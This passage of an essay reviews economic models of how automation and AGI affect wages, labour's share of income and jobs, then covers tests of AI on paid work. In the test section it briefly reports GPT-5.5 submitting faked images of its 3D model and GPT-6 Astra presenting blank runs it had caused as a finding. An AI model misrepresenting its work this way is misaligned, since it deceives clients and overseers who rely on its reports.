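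Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for assuming a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. First, estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are nearly always below one, averaging about 0.3 in one review of the literature. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the capital-labour estimates also reflect firms' ability to move tasks from people to machines when prices change. Second, the share of private business output that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3%, even though computing power has grown enormously. The machine owners in the spinning example lose income in the same way when yarn becomes abundant.

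I find the second argument the more persuasive for ordinary computers, but neither tells us much about machines that can do new tasks.

 

Other estimates are higher. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for a group of eleven other rich countries. Nakamura and Zeira's model requires an elasticity above one between tasks, because otherwise firms would have no reason to adopt new tasks.

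The choice of elasticity changes what happens to workers. Suppose the elasticity between spinning and weaving is 2, so that cheap yarn can largely make up for scarce weaving, and the economy starts from the same point. The wage is again flat until the machines make two units. At ten units, the wage is 0.81 and the labour share is 31%, compared with 1.39 and 83% at the lower elasticity. At a hundred units, the wage is 2.02, higher than it could ever go at the lower elasticity, but the labour share is only 12%. As the machines make more, the wage keeps rising without limit and the labour share falls towards zero.

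*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds that more AI can raise wages while lowering the labour share, in a model that includes ordinary capital. This happens when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is between 1 and about 3. Above that range, both wages and the labour share fall.

Autor and Kausik argue that in rich countries a lower labour share already goes with higher wages. This happens when automation raises output per hour by proportionally more than it cuts the share. They estimate that a lower share would raise wages in all twelve countries they study, and that the falling American share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

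The 16% estimate has two problems. First, it assumes that technology drove the fall in labour's share. If employers' market power drove it instead, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. Second, their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the result depends on the units. American capital per hour is between one dollar and a thousand dollars, so measuring it in thousands would reverse the sign of the main term. Wages can rise as labour's share falls, but this estimate of the rise deserves little weight.

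### Whether firms can get around the weak links

When machines make ten units of yarn in the original example, a unit of weaving sells for 1.39 and a unit of spinning for 0.056. Weaving is worth about 25 times as much, so the scarcity that raises weavers' wages also gives inventors more reason to build a machine that replaces them.

In the forward-looking model of Jones and Tonetti, a single stock of ideas improves machines across all tasks at once, so inventors can't concentrate on the bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that they would. He also suggests treating AI agents as a growing population of digital workers, which would relieve the labour shortage that slows growth in the model. He doubts that research will keep producing ideas at the rate fitted to past decades once AI is helping with it. He admits that nobody has yet built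 a model with these changes.

Firms can also reorganise work to remove a weak link. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, and AI can run several adjacent steps as a chain. Suppose a person is better than AI at checking a figure halfway through a report. Handing the report over and back takes time, so the firm may let AI do the checking as well. People can therefore lose a step even where they have the comparative advantage.

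The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes the dates. Its author thinks the elasticity will stop mattering for workers once the remaining weak links are things like energy supply instead of human labour. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might stay human for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. The blog's author expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and expects the economy to be growing at least 30% a year by 2040.

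That forecast depends on robots improving at physical work as fast as AI has improved at cognitive work, which is far from certain. Jones points out that driverless cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since the early competitions. But the blog is right that history can't settle the question. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much of the work it does now, and their figure of 2% a year is for machines that engineers built for one task at a time.

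## Task-based models in which machines can do all work

Wages rose in the spinning and weaving example because machines couldn't weave. Suppose somebody now invents a machine that does either task equally well. M units of machine work and the two people's units become interchangeable, firms split the M + 2 units evenly between spinning and weaving, and output is

Y = (M + 2) ÷ 2

An extra worker adds half a unit of output regardless of the number of machines, so the wage stays at 0.5 and labour's share of income is 2 ÷ (M + 2).

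| Machine output | Machines only spin: output | Wage | Labour share | Machines do both: output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.33 | 1.39 | 83% | 6 | 0.50 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 3.99 | 1.99 | 99.8% | 501 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

With ten units of machine work, the new machine raises output by 80% and cuts the wage by 64%. With 1,000 units, the wage was almost at its ceiling of 2 before the new machine, so workers lose more, while output grows 125-fold. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, found the same contrast in a more general model, where automating some steps of a task raises demand for human work on the other steps, but automating all of them lowers demand for human work.

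But people also earned 0.5 before there were any machines, so workers in the example lose exactly what they had gained from spinning machines. Economists disagree about wages under full automation partly because they measure from different starting points.

### Why bottleneck work passes to machines

Restrepo (2025) works out the general case in *We Won't be Missed*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of economically valuable work with some finite amount of compute. That amount may be enormous, so AGI makes it possible to replace everybody, but not necessarily worthwhile. The definition includes physical work, for which "compute" covers both the computing and the energy that a robot needs. He also assumes that total compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

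He then sorts work by what happens to it as the economy grows. *Bottleneck* work must either expand with the economy or become infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. *Supplementary* work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without its price rising indefinitely. Possible examples are hospitality, crafts, customer support, judging and, he suggests, academic economics.

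If only people do a bottleneck task, its value rises for as long as the rest of the economy grows. Because a machine could do the task with a finite amount of compute, the work eventually becomes worth more than the compute, and firms automate it.

In the example, suppose weaving a unit takes a machine 20 times as much compute as spinning one. Machines only spin at first. Once they make about nine units of yarn, a unit of weaving is worth 20 units of spinning, so firms start weaving by machine too. If weaving took a million times as much compute as spinning, firms would start doing so at 2,000 units of yarn. People keep their comparative advantage in weaving throughout, but compute becomes so abundant that firms want it for both tasks.

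### What people earn afterwards

After machines have taken on all the bottleneck work, people and compute simply add up. If there is no supplementary work, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is total compute, H is the compute it would take to do everything people do, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. A person's wage is A times the compute that the person's work saves. In the example with the factor of 20, each weaver saves 20 units of compute worth 0.067 each, so the wage settles at 1.34. With a factor of a million it settles just below 2, and with a factor of one at 0.5. The more people's relative strengths differ from the machines', the more of the earlier gain people keep.

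People can keep doing supplementary work only while their wages are lower than the cost of the compute that would replace them. Tractors put the same limit on the value of a horse. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the idea that people can keep supplementary work as a conclusion about most human work, but Restrepo presents it only as a possibility.

Labour's share of income is at most H ÷ (Q + H), where H is the computing power equivalent to all human workers and Q is the available compute. This limit tends to zero as compute grows. Restrepo puts the human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a few billion workers are equivalent to at least 10²⁴. The world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second in the estimate he cites, and might reach 10⁵⁴ in the distant future. On these figures, compute would have to grow at least a thousandfold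 before its income matched labour's.

The fall could come much sooner than that, because a computer may need far less computation than a brain to do the same work. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer adds two numbers in one operation, while a brain uses the equivalent of billions.

### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced exactly as people did before it, they would earn the old wages. If markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible, this move can't raise total output, so those workers must already add at least that much to output where they are. In the example, the two people could ignore the machines and make one unit between them, or 0.5 each.

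The argument is valid, but it is less reassuring for today's workers than it seems. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute at all. The weavers in the table lose 64% of their pay, which is consistent with his rule because they still earn what they would have earned with no machines. The rule also applies to total wages, so some groups of workers can lose heavily if others gain.

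Whether a worker's pay moves to its new level smoothly or suddenly depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate a task only when its value has risen to match the cost, and pay changes smoothly. If know-how is scarce, firms may automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and workers whose last irreplaceable skill has been automated take a sudden pay cut. For example, if a weaving machine with the factor of 20 arrives only after yarn has reached 1,000 units, the wage drops immediately from 1.99 to 1.34.

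Technical progress could lift wages again. In an extension of the model, compute also does scientific research, and the resulting ideas make people and machines more productive. If compute grew by 30% a year and each 10% improvement in technology took 30% more research, wages would grow by 10% a year and output by 40%. Labour's share of income would still fall towards zero. I expect this would be a good outcome for most people, provided the land and energy they need don't become too expensive.

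### Objections from Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian

Restrepo assumes that doubling all work doubles output, that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and that competition leads employers to pay workers what they add to output. In *Discussion*, a comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question each of these assumptions. They also doubt his definition of AGI, because they think some work, such as competing in a sprint, is valuable only if a person does it. Restrepo thinks enough compute can make up for the missing human touch.

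They concede that this matters less than it appears. The economy can grow without limit as long as machines can do *enough* kinds of work, so athletes might keep their jobs while labour's share of income shrank much as Restrepo predicts.

They are less convinced that workers would gain. Moving from today's partial automation to full automation could lower pay, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. If the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, workers might not even be paid the value of what they add to output. This seems to me the most serious gap in the paper, because the no-AGI argument relies on efficient markets, which depend on institutions that the transition might weaken.

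Their last objection is that compute may not keep growing. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cite an estimate that people will stay cheaper than machines for decades at many visual tasks machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. But the cost of AI of a given quality has recently fallen much faster, as with the 280-fold drop for GPT-3.5-level systems. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt predictions of when full automation will happen, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will happen at all.

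### Land, energy and other inputs that stay scarce

The no-AGI zone would need land, energy and materials, and the AI economy would bid for them too. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in this case. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of such inputs, and that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, though a rise in that total would be little help to people who own no land.

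If machines can replace people in all work and land always receives 5% of income, every doubling of the combined number of workers and machines lowers the wage by about 3.4%. This happens because the same amount of land is shared among more of them. A thousandfold increase lowers the wage by 29%. If land received 20% of income, the same increase would lower it by three-quarters.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) report in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that natural resources currently receive less than 5% of income and that this share isn't noticeably rising. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit on resources is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. It would matter more if land were hard to replace with other inputs, because land's share of income would then rise as machines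 multiplied.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects that better technology might outweigh the effect of scarce land on wages for many years after AGI arrives. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, adding machines lowers wages, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution, when farmland was the scarce input.

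In the past, pay couldn't stay below what a person needs to live, because the population would shrink. Machines that cost less to maintain than a person would remove that floor. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. His long-run argument is strong if machines can replace people in all work. The 20-year figure depends more on whether factories and railways can expand as fast as the number of AI workers, which he does not model.

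Scarce land can also hurt workers through prices, because a wage that buys far more software could buy less housing. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) uses a small model to show that automation raises the rent on a fixed resource exactly when total spending on the automated goods falls. Suppose a family spends $600 a month on goods and $400 on rent, and the price of goods halves. If the family buys the same goods for $300, it has $300 more to bid for housing, as do its neighbours, and rents rise. If it buys three times as many goods, it spends $900 on them and rents fall.

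### When automation outruns investment

Machines, buildings and other capital can run short, as land can. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* is about a shortage of capital, as is Allen's account of early industrial Britain.

In one task-based model, tasks differ in how much compute a machine needs to do them, and a rising threshold marks which tasks machines can do. Below the threshold, one unit of capital does as much as one worker. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, as in the weaving example. People earn more than machines as long as labour is scarce in the tasks only people can do. When too few of those tasks remain, some workers crowd into them and the rest compete with machines for the tasks below the threshold. Everyone's wage then drops to what a unit of capital earns.

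Labour can stop being scarce well before machines can do everything. This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches K ÷ (K + L), where K is the stock of capital and L the number of workers. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and 61% of tasks automated. Without further investment, labour would stop being scarce at 82%, when nearly a fifth of tasks would still require people. The weak links described in the previous section therefore protect wages only if there are enough of them to keep most people busy.

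Investment moves the turning point further away, so wages depend on a race between capital and automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks a year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
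| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail stays human | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

The 20 and 5 years are assumptions taken from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, and the model doesn't make them more credible. The model does show the order of events. Once machines do everything in the model, the economy grows by 18% a year while wages stand still.

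With the paper's starting values, the wage falls 64%, from about 1.40 to 0.50, which is also the model's wage in an economy with no automation. This collapse is therefore compatible with Restrepo's reassurance, because workers lose what they gained from past automation but their wage doesn't fall below its level before automation.

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) objects to how Korinek and Suh calculate the low level at which wages would settle. He says theory alone gives no guidance on that level, and that an equally defensible calculation could produce any answer. In one of his own models, robots use the same tools as people, so adding robots is like adding people, and wages stay the same if equipment grows in proportion to the combined number of people and robots.

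In that model, wages depend on the cost of a robot that can match a person. Suppose a worker now uses $150,000 of equipment, and a third of income goes to the owners of equipment. After investors have built all the robots they want, wages are unchanged if such a robot costs $300,000, about 21% lower if it costs $150,000, and about 63% lower if it costs $15,000. Wages fall because investors build many robots when they are cheap, which leaves less equipment for each worker, human or robot. For office work, the "robot" is mostly a share of a data centre, which is probably closer to the cheap end of this range.

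#### How fast is too fast

Korinek and Suh also derive how fast automation can proceed without pushing wages to the floor when some human tasks always remain. In their simulations, capital can eventually grow by 18% a year, so wages would end at the floor if machines took over more than 18% of the remaining human tasks every year, a pace that halves those tasks in under four years. Below 9% a year, faster automation means faster wage growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the past pace of automation was roughly 2% a year.

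The 18% limit depends on generous assumptions, so the danger may be less remote than it looks. The figure is based on an almost fully automated economy that, in the long run, produces output worth half its capital stock each year and whose owners reinvest 56% of that output. If they reinvested 30%, capital would grow by only 5% a year, and the limit would fall to 5%. The limit also describes only the long run. In the bout-of-automation scenario, automation eventually slows enough for wages to grow, but only after several years of collapsed pay.

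A shortage of compute could produce a milder version of that slump. Korinek and Suh consider a sudden advance that makes it possible to automate many tasks before anyone has built the chips to do them. Wages fall as the chips arrive and replace people. Wages start to rise again once all workers have left those tasks, even while investors are still putting all their money into chips.

Adding a fixed input such as minerals makes the results worse for workers. In the business-as-usual case, if the input receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, although some tasks are never automated. The fixed input lowers the return on investment, so capital eventually stops growing while automation continues. This simulation is a harsh case because it leaves out all technical progress except automation.

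A government could slow automation to protect wages. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, the policy that maximises wage growth would start holding automation back in year 14, and wages would then keep growing exponentially. The economy would lose little output at first but would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. This would make the policy increasingly difficult to defend, especially if other countries didn't follow it.

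### Jobs that survive while labour income shrinks

In the models so far, everyone who wants work has it, and any loss to workers takes the form of lower pay. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) describe how workers can instead lose their jobs. They treat each job as a bundle of core tasks, and a person keeps the job as long as at least one of those tasks still needs a human.

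Under this rule, many jobs can survive extensive automation. If every job had ten core tasks and machines could do a random 80% of all tasks, 89% of jobs would still need a person. That share would fall to 40% if machines could do 95% of tasks, and to about 10% at 99%. Near full automation, the number of jobs and total labour income shrink together, so income per remaining job can hold steady or rise. That average covers only people who still have a job, so pay statistics could look healthy throughout such a transition. This is a reason to watch the share of adults in work as well.

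Edhan and Hellman also note that automation needs investment, some of which comes from workers' savings. If automation cuts labour income too fast, it could reduce its own funding, until income from capital and AI is enough to finance further automation, a point they call *breakaway*. I doubt that the need for workers' savings would slow automation much. In Allen's account of nineteenth-century Britain, workers saved nothing on average, and the owners of capital and land financed mechanisation.

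*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's premise, arguing that people will stay essential for deciding what AI should do, checking the results and taking legal responsibility. If firms expand AI work faster than people can check it, they produce things that look useful but aren't, which damages the economy's capital. Checking seems likely to be a bottleneck for some years, but, as with the AI-drafted contracts, only until software can do it as well as people. Legal responsibility is a more secure role for people because lawmakers can reserve it for them whatever machines can do.

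Most of these models assume that AI firms compete. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the owner of the AI instead collects a licence fee of about an eighth of output, and the fee roughly doubles if the owner's pricing power grows as automation spreads. In a country that imports its AI, this income goes abroad. A high fee also makes people more expensive to replace, so it could support some workers' wages while shrinking the rest of the country's income.

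### Which of the three conditions each model needs

Restrepo's floor under average wages doesn't depend on the three conditions behind past benign transitions. It would hold even if no new occupations appeared, no work were reserved for people and the technology spread instantly, as long as land and energy stayed plentiful and markets stayed competitive. But the floor is the average wage in an economy without machines. Keeping today's wages requires either work that machines can do only at great cost or technical progress that also makes people more productive. Keeping labour's share of income requires human work that the economy can't grow without and that machines never take over.

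Slow diffusion matters most in Korinek and Suh's model, where it gives investment time to catch up. It can't save wages if machines eventually do everything, but it determines whether a bout of automation makes wages dip or collapse. Whether wages recover depends on human-specific work. Korinek and Suh show that reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, can keep wages growing even when machines could do all jobs. For Edhan and Hellman, a single human task is enough to keep a job from disappearing, but not to maintain the number of jobs.

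New occupations help workers least in these models. Korinek and Suh break work down into basic operations of the brain and treat a new occupation as a new combination of old operations. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, which consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading the output and deciding whether to try again. People did all of these things long before AI existed. A new occupation would therefore provide jobs for displaced workers only if it included at least one operation that machines still couldn't do.

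## Spending data and experiments on demand for human work

When machines did only part of the work, employers needed many workers only if customers bought enough of the product. For much of the industrial era customers did, because machines made goods cheaper and people bought far more of them as prices fell.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Textiles, steel and car-making all added workers for more decades than they shed them, even though output per worker rose fast throughout, as Bessen (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. Employment later fell sharply. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from more than 300,000 to 16,000 in American mills making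 cotton and synthetic cloth, and from more than 500,000 to 100,000 in steelworks.

The outcome depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. In Bessen's model, competition makes prices fall in step with the labour needed per unit. If wages stay the same, then for small changes

% change in jobs ≈ (elasticity − 1) × % change in output per worker

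Better machines create jobs in the industry that uses them if the elasticity of demand is above one, and destroy jobs if it is below one. Bessen estimated the elasticity near the beginning and end of each industry's record. The last two columns show the model's results for a 10% rise in output per worker.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Effect on jobs, early | Effect on jobs, late |
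|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | +11% | −9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | +27% | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | +73% | −8% |

The elasticity falls because people value some uses of a product more than others. Someone will pay a lot for a first set of clothes but will buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. While cloth is expensive, most of its possible uses aren't worth the price, so each price cut leads to many new purchases. Once people have all the clothes and curtains they want, further cuts lead to hardly any.

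The model closely fits the consumption of all three goods, but Bessen fitted the curves to records that already contained the rise and the fall, so the close fit is a weaker test than it seems. The model also leaves out trade, and employment dropped below its predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, when imports grew.

Where customers have large unmet needs, faster automation creates jobs faster. Radiology may be a current example. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet Chicago Booth Review reports a persistent shortage of radiologists, with backlogs of more than a month at some hospitals. Part of the demand comes from an ageing population, so cheaper scan-reading doesn't explain all of it.

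Bessen limits the argument to ten or twenty years, partly because markets become saturated. Cloth took two centuries to become about a thousand times cheaper, whereas the cost of AI as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in two years. If providers of a service passed on savings of that size, customers could soon have all they wanted of it, and the boom in jobs might end before many people had trained for them.

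The other reason is that demand for a product helps workers only while making it takes some labour, as it nearly always did in the past. Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Other occupations disappeared because people stopped wanting the service or because a new technology made it obsolete.

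### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Bank tellers are the best-known example of demand preserving an occupation. Demand for tellers held up partly because banks opened more branches. Bessen (2015) adds in *Toil and Technology* that tellers' remaining work became more valuable once machines dispensed cash, because tellers who knew the customers could sell them loans and other services.

Vanguard's chief economist applies the bank-teller story to AI in Fortune (2026) and says that total teller employment stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. Employment has fallen since then, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* puts the number of teller jobs at 339,200 in 2025. It projects a further 13% fall by 2035, while employment in all occupations grows by 3%.

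The size of the fall in teller jobs so far is uncertain. A University of Michigan page on cash machines gives about 600,000 tellers in 2010, up from just under 300,000 in 1970. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30%, which implies fewer than 490,000 tellers in 2010. By either count, the occupation has lost well over 100,000 jobs.

Customers can now deposit a cheque by photographing it, so making branches cheaper to run no longer brings in enough extra business to keep tellers employed. Unlike a teller who was 35 in 1985, one who was 35 in 2010 could not count on keeping the job until retirement.

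An AI tool that speeds up part of an accountant's work could increase demand for accountants for years. A later system that lets a business run without an accountant could then end that demand.

### Why spending moved to services

Once people had most of the food and manufactured goods they wanted, they spent more of their money on services. Part of the reason is *Baumol's cost disease*, in which services whose productivity hardly rises become more expensive relative to everything else and take a growing share of spending.

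Suppose an economy has two workers. One makes 10 shirts a day and the other gives 10 haircuts, and each earns $100, so a shirt and a haircut both cost $10. Then a machine lets a shirtmaker produce 100 shirts a day, while a haircut takes as long as before. If the wage stays at $100, a shirt now costs $1 and a haircut still costs $10. The two might choose to buy 20 shirts for $20 and 18 haircuts for $180. Haircuts have then gone from half to 90% of both spending and working time, and both workers are better off.

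Services have taken in displaced workers for two centuries, largely because they were hard to automate. Shirts needed little labour once they were cheap, for example, but no machine could cut hair.

Rising incomes also change what people want. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas relies on a 2021 study in which Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri attributed more than 75% of the long-run shift among farming, manufacturing and services to income and about a quarter to relative prices. A good or service has an *income elasticity* above one if its sales grow faster than income. Income elasticity is low for food and high for many services.

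Bessen gives prices more weight. American income per person rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold, so the fall in price was probably the bigger influence on how much cloth people bought. The two findings are compatible, since Bessen's is about single products and the other is about broad sectors. For AI, the income effect is more hopeful than the price effect, because it would push spending towards personal services even if machines improved at the same rate in every sector.

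But today's AI is aimed at services. If it can do the work, tutoring or bookkeeping could follow the same path as cloth. Whether a service keeps employing people depends on why people do the work now, either because machines can't or because customers want a person.

### Tests of AI on paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* is one of the more realistic tests of the technical barrier. The data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, collected 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and were worth over $144,000 in total, an average of about $600 each. An AI system gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable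 client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best system passed 2.5% of the projects, and a later one reached 4.17%. According to *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI said in June 2026 that agents misread briefs, left parts out and failed to fit the parts together, and she did not expect rapid improvement. Less than a month later the best score was 16.1%.

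That score belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports 8.3% for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8, and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of the jump came from the set-up. A second AI agent played the client, opening the files and sending faulty work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. Claude Fable 5 also had up to $150 to spend on each project, against $50 for the others. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls interrupted the test. Counting the other 22 as failures would still give it 14.6%.

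Even $150 is a quarter of the average project's price, so AI's cost would not protect many freelancers if it could do the work. Among these projects, AI did no worse on those that take people longer, contrary to the usual assumption.

When AI systems replaced the human judges, they overrated GPT-5.5's work nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its 3D model, and a judge could discover the fakes only by opening the model.

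The research group Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Each task came with a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average, and that a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the blanks as an important finding about the models.

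A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard.

Some tasks can be closer to automation than an average score suggests. A report that meets 90% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the other 10%, and that person has to be nearly as skilled as whoever would have written it. If the report meets all the requirements, that person is no longer needed. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got the charts right on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

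AI can now make routine charts, handle clearly defined coding and data analysis well, and operate ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the previous model. AI still struggles with open-ended judgement, noticing its own mistakes and delivering whole projects, though the freelance scores suggest it is improving at these.

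For now, AI also creates work for people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. People do that work because AI can't yet do all of it, so only AI's technical limits protect it.

All these tests produce a file or take place on a screen, so good scores on them are little evidence of how well AI could do nursing or plumbing. Progress at office work doesn't translate directly into progress at physical work, which needs a machine for each job site as well as software. In the warehouse that Bessen described in 2015, a robot brought the shelf and a person picked the item off it, but robots have had more than a decade to improve since then.

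### What buyers pay for a human maker

If buyers want a person to do the work, better machines won't necessarily eliminate the job. Imas calls this part of the economy the *relational sector*, which covers goods and services whose value depends partly on a human providing them. His examples include teachers, nurses, therapists, clergy, live performers and tailors.

He supports the idea with experiments. In one, he and Kristóf Madarász offered people a product and told some of them that a random group would have no chance to get it. Those people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product. They were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off, and the exclusion was random, so they couldn't infer anything about quality from it. They seem to have valued having something that others wanted and couldn't have.

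In another experiment, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints after reading how much AI had been involved in making them. They bid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy than when there were many, but only 21% more for an AI-generated one. Imas attributes the gap to people seeing anything made with AI as reproducible, however few copies exist.

The experiment doesn't fully support Imas's argument. It measured what rarity adds to a price, and rarity raised the price of AI prints too, so buyers will pay more for exclusivity even when the maker isn't human. Rich people who want what others can't have might also spend their money on beachfront land, which employs hardly anyone. And the artist's story is an unusually large part of what art buyers pay for, so a premium on prints is weak evidence about what parents will pay for a human childminder.

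The bidders also knew how each print had been made. A blind comparison can show only which picture people like better. Buyers pay a premium for human work only when they know and believe that a human made it. Sellers of AI work would gain by passing it off as handmade, so a large market for human work would need reliable proof of who made what. Imas expects "provenance certifiers" to become an occupation.

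When the product is a file, clients seem to care less about who makes it. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, and the hourly rate became more useful.

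Clients may have stopped caring who does the work, or they may care as much as ever but learn less from profiles because AI lets any freelancer write a polished one. In either case, freelancers in these fields can't count on clients' preference for human workers to hold up their pay.

### Whether quality can replace the human touch

Restrepo thinks that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would refuse the best medical care for a sick child because a machine provided it. In his model, a customer's preference for people only increases the compute needed to automate the work, so machines may eventually win the customer over as compute gets cheaper.

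This is persuasive for medicine, because patients mostly want to get well. Most bank customers have already made a similar choice by switching to the app, which was quicker, and no longer visiting branches. Bessen thought in 2015 that tellers' personal relationships with customers were becoming more valuable, and he may have been right about small businesses.

Imas cites Starbucks as evidence on the other side. Machines that make good coffee have existed for years, and the company tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer staff. It then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas per café. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with keeping customers in the cafés longer. Only the notes require a person, so the case shows demand for comfort as much as for human contact.

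Restrepo and Imas are partly talking about different goods. More compute can improve a diagnosis, but it can't turn a printed picture into one that a particular person painted. Truth on the Market's *Why Humans Are (Probably) Not Headed for the Glue Factory* criticizes predictions that AI will replace people for relying almost entirely on the phrase "perfect substitute." If a buyer wants a human, no machine is a perfect substitute, however capable it is.

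Most care and teaching fall somewhere in between. In 2015, Bessen listed the bedside manner needed to guide patients through hard choices among the skills computers lacked, but machines can acquire skills. Imas would count bedside manner as something patients value because it comes from a person. Nobody can tell which view is right while only people can do it well. The test will be whether patients pay extra for a nurse once a machine has an excellent bedside manner.

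Restrepo's argument also holds only if people judge the machine on results. Some parents will want a human teacher for a young child even if the software teaches reading better, because they want the child to spend the day with people. That preference could last for generations or fade among people who grew up with AI companions.

### Whether preference could employ most people

Dwarkesh Patel asked Imas on his podcast whether people serving other people could ever be a large part of the economy. Imas estimates that nearly 50 million people in the United States work in education, care, hospitality, therapy and similar local services. That is roughly three in ten of the about 160 million Americans with jobs.

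Customers' preference for human workers probably protects far fewer jobs on its own. These sectors employ cooks, cleaners and administrators whom customers never meet, and many of the other workers have their jobs partly because no machine can yet lift a patient or watch a room of four-year-olds. But some lawyers and salespeople outside these sectors keep clients who want to deal with a person. If preference had to provide work for everyone, a sector of 50 million workers would have to more than triple.

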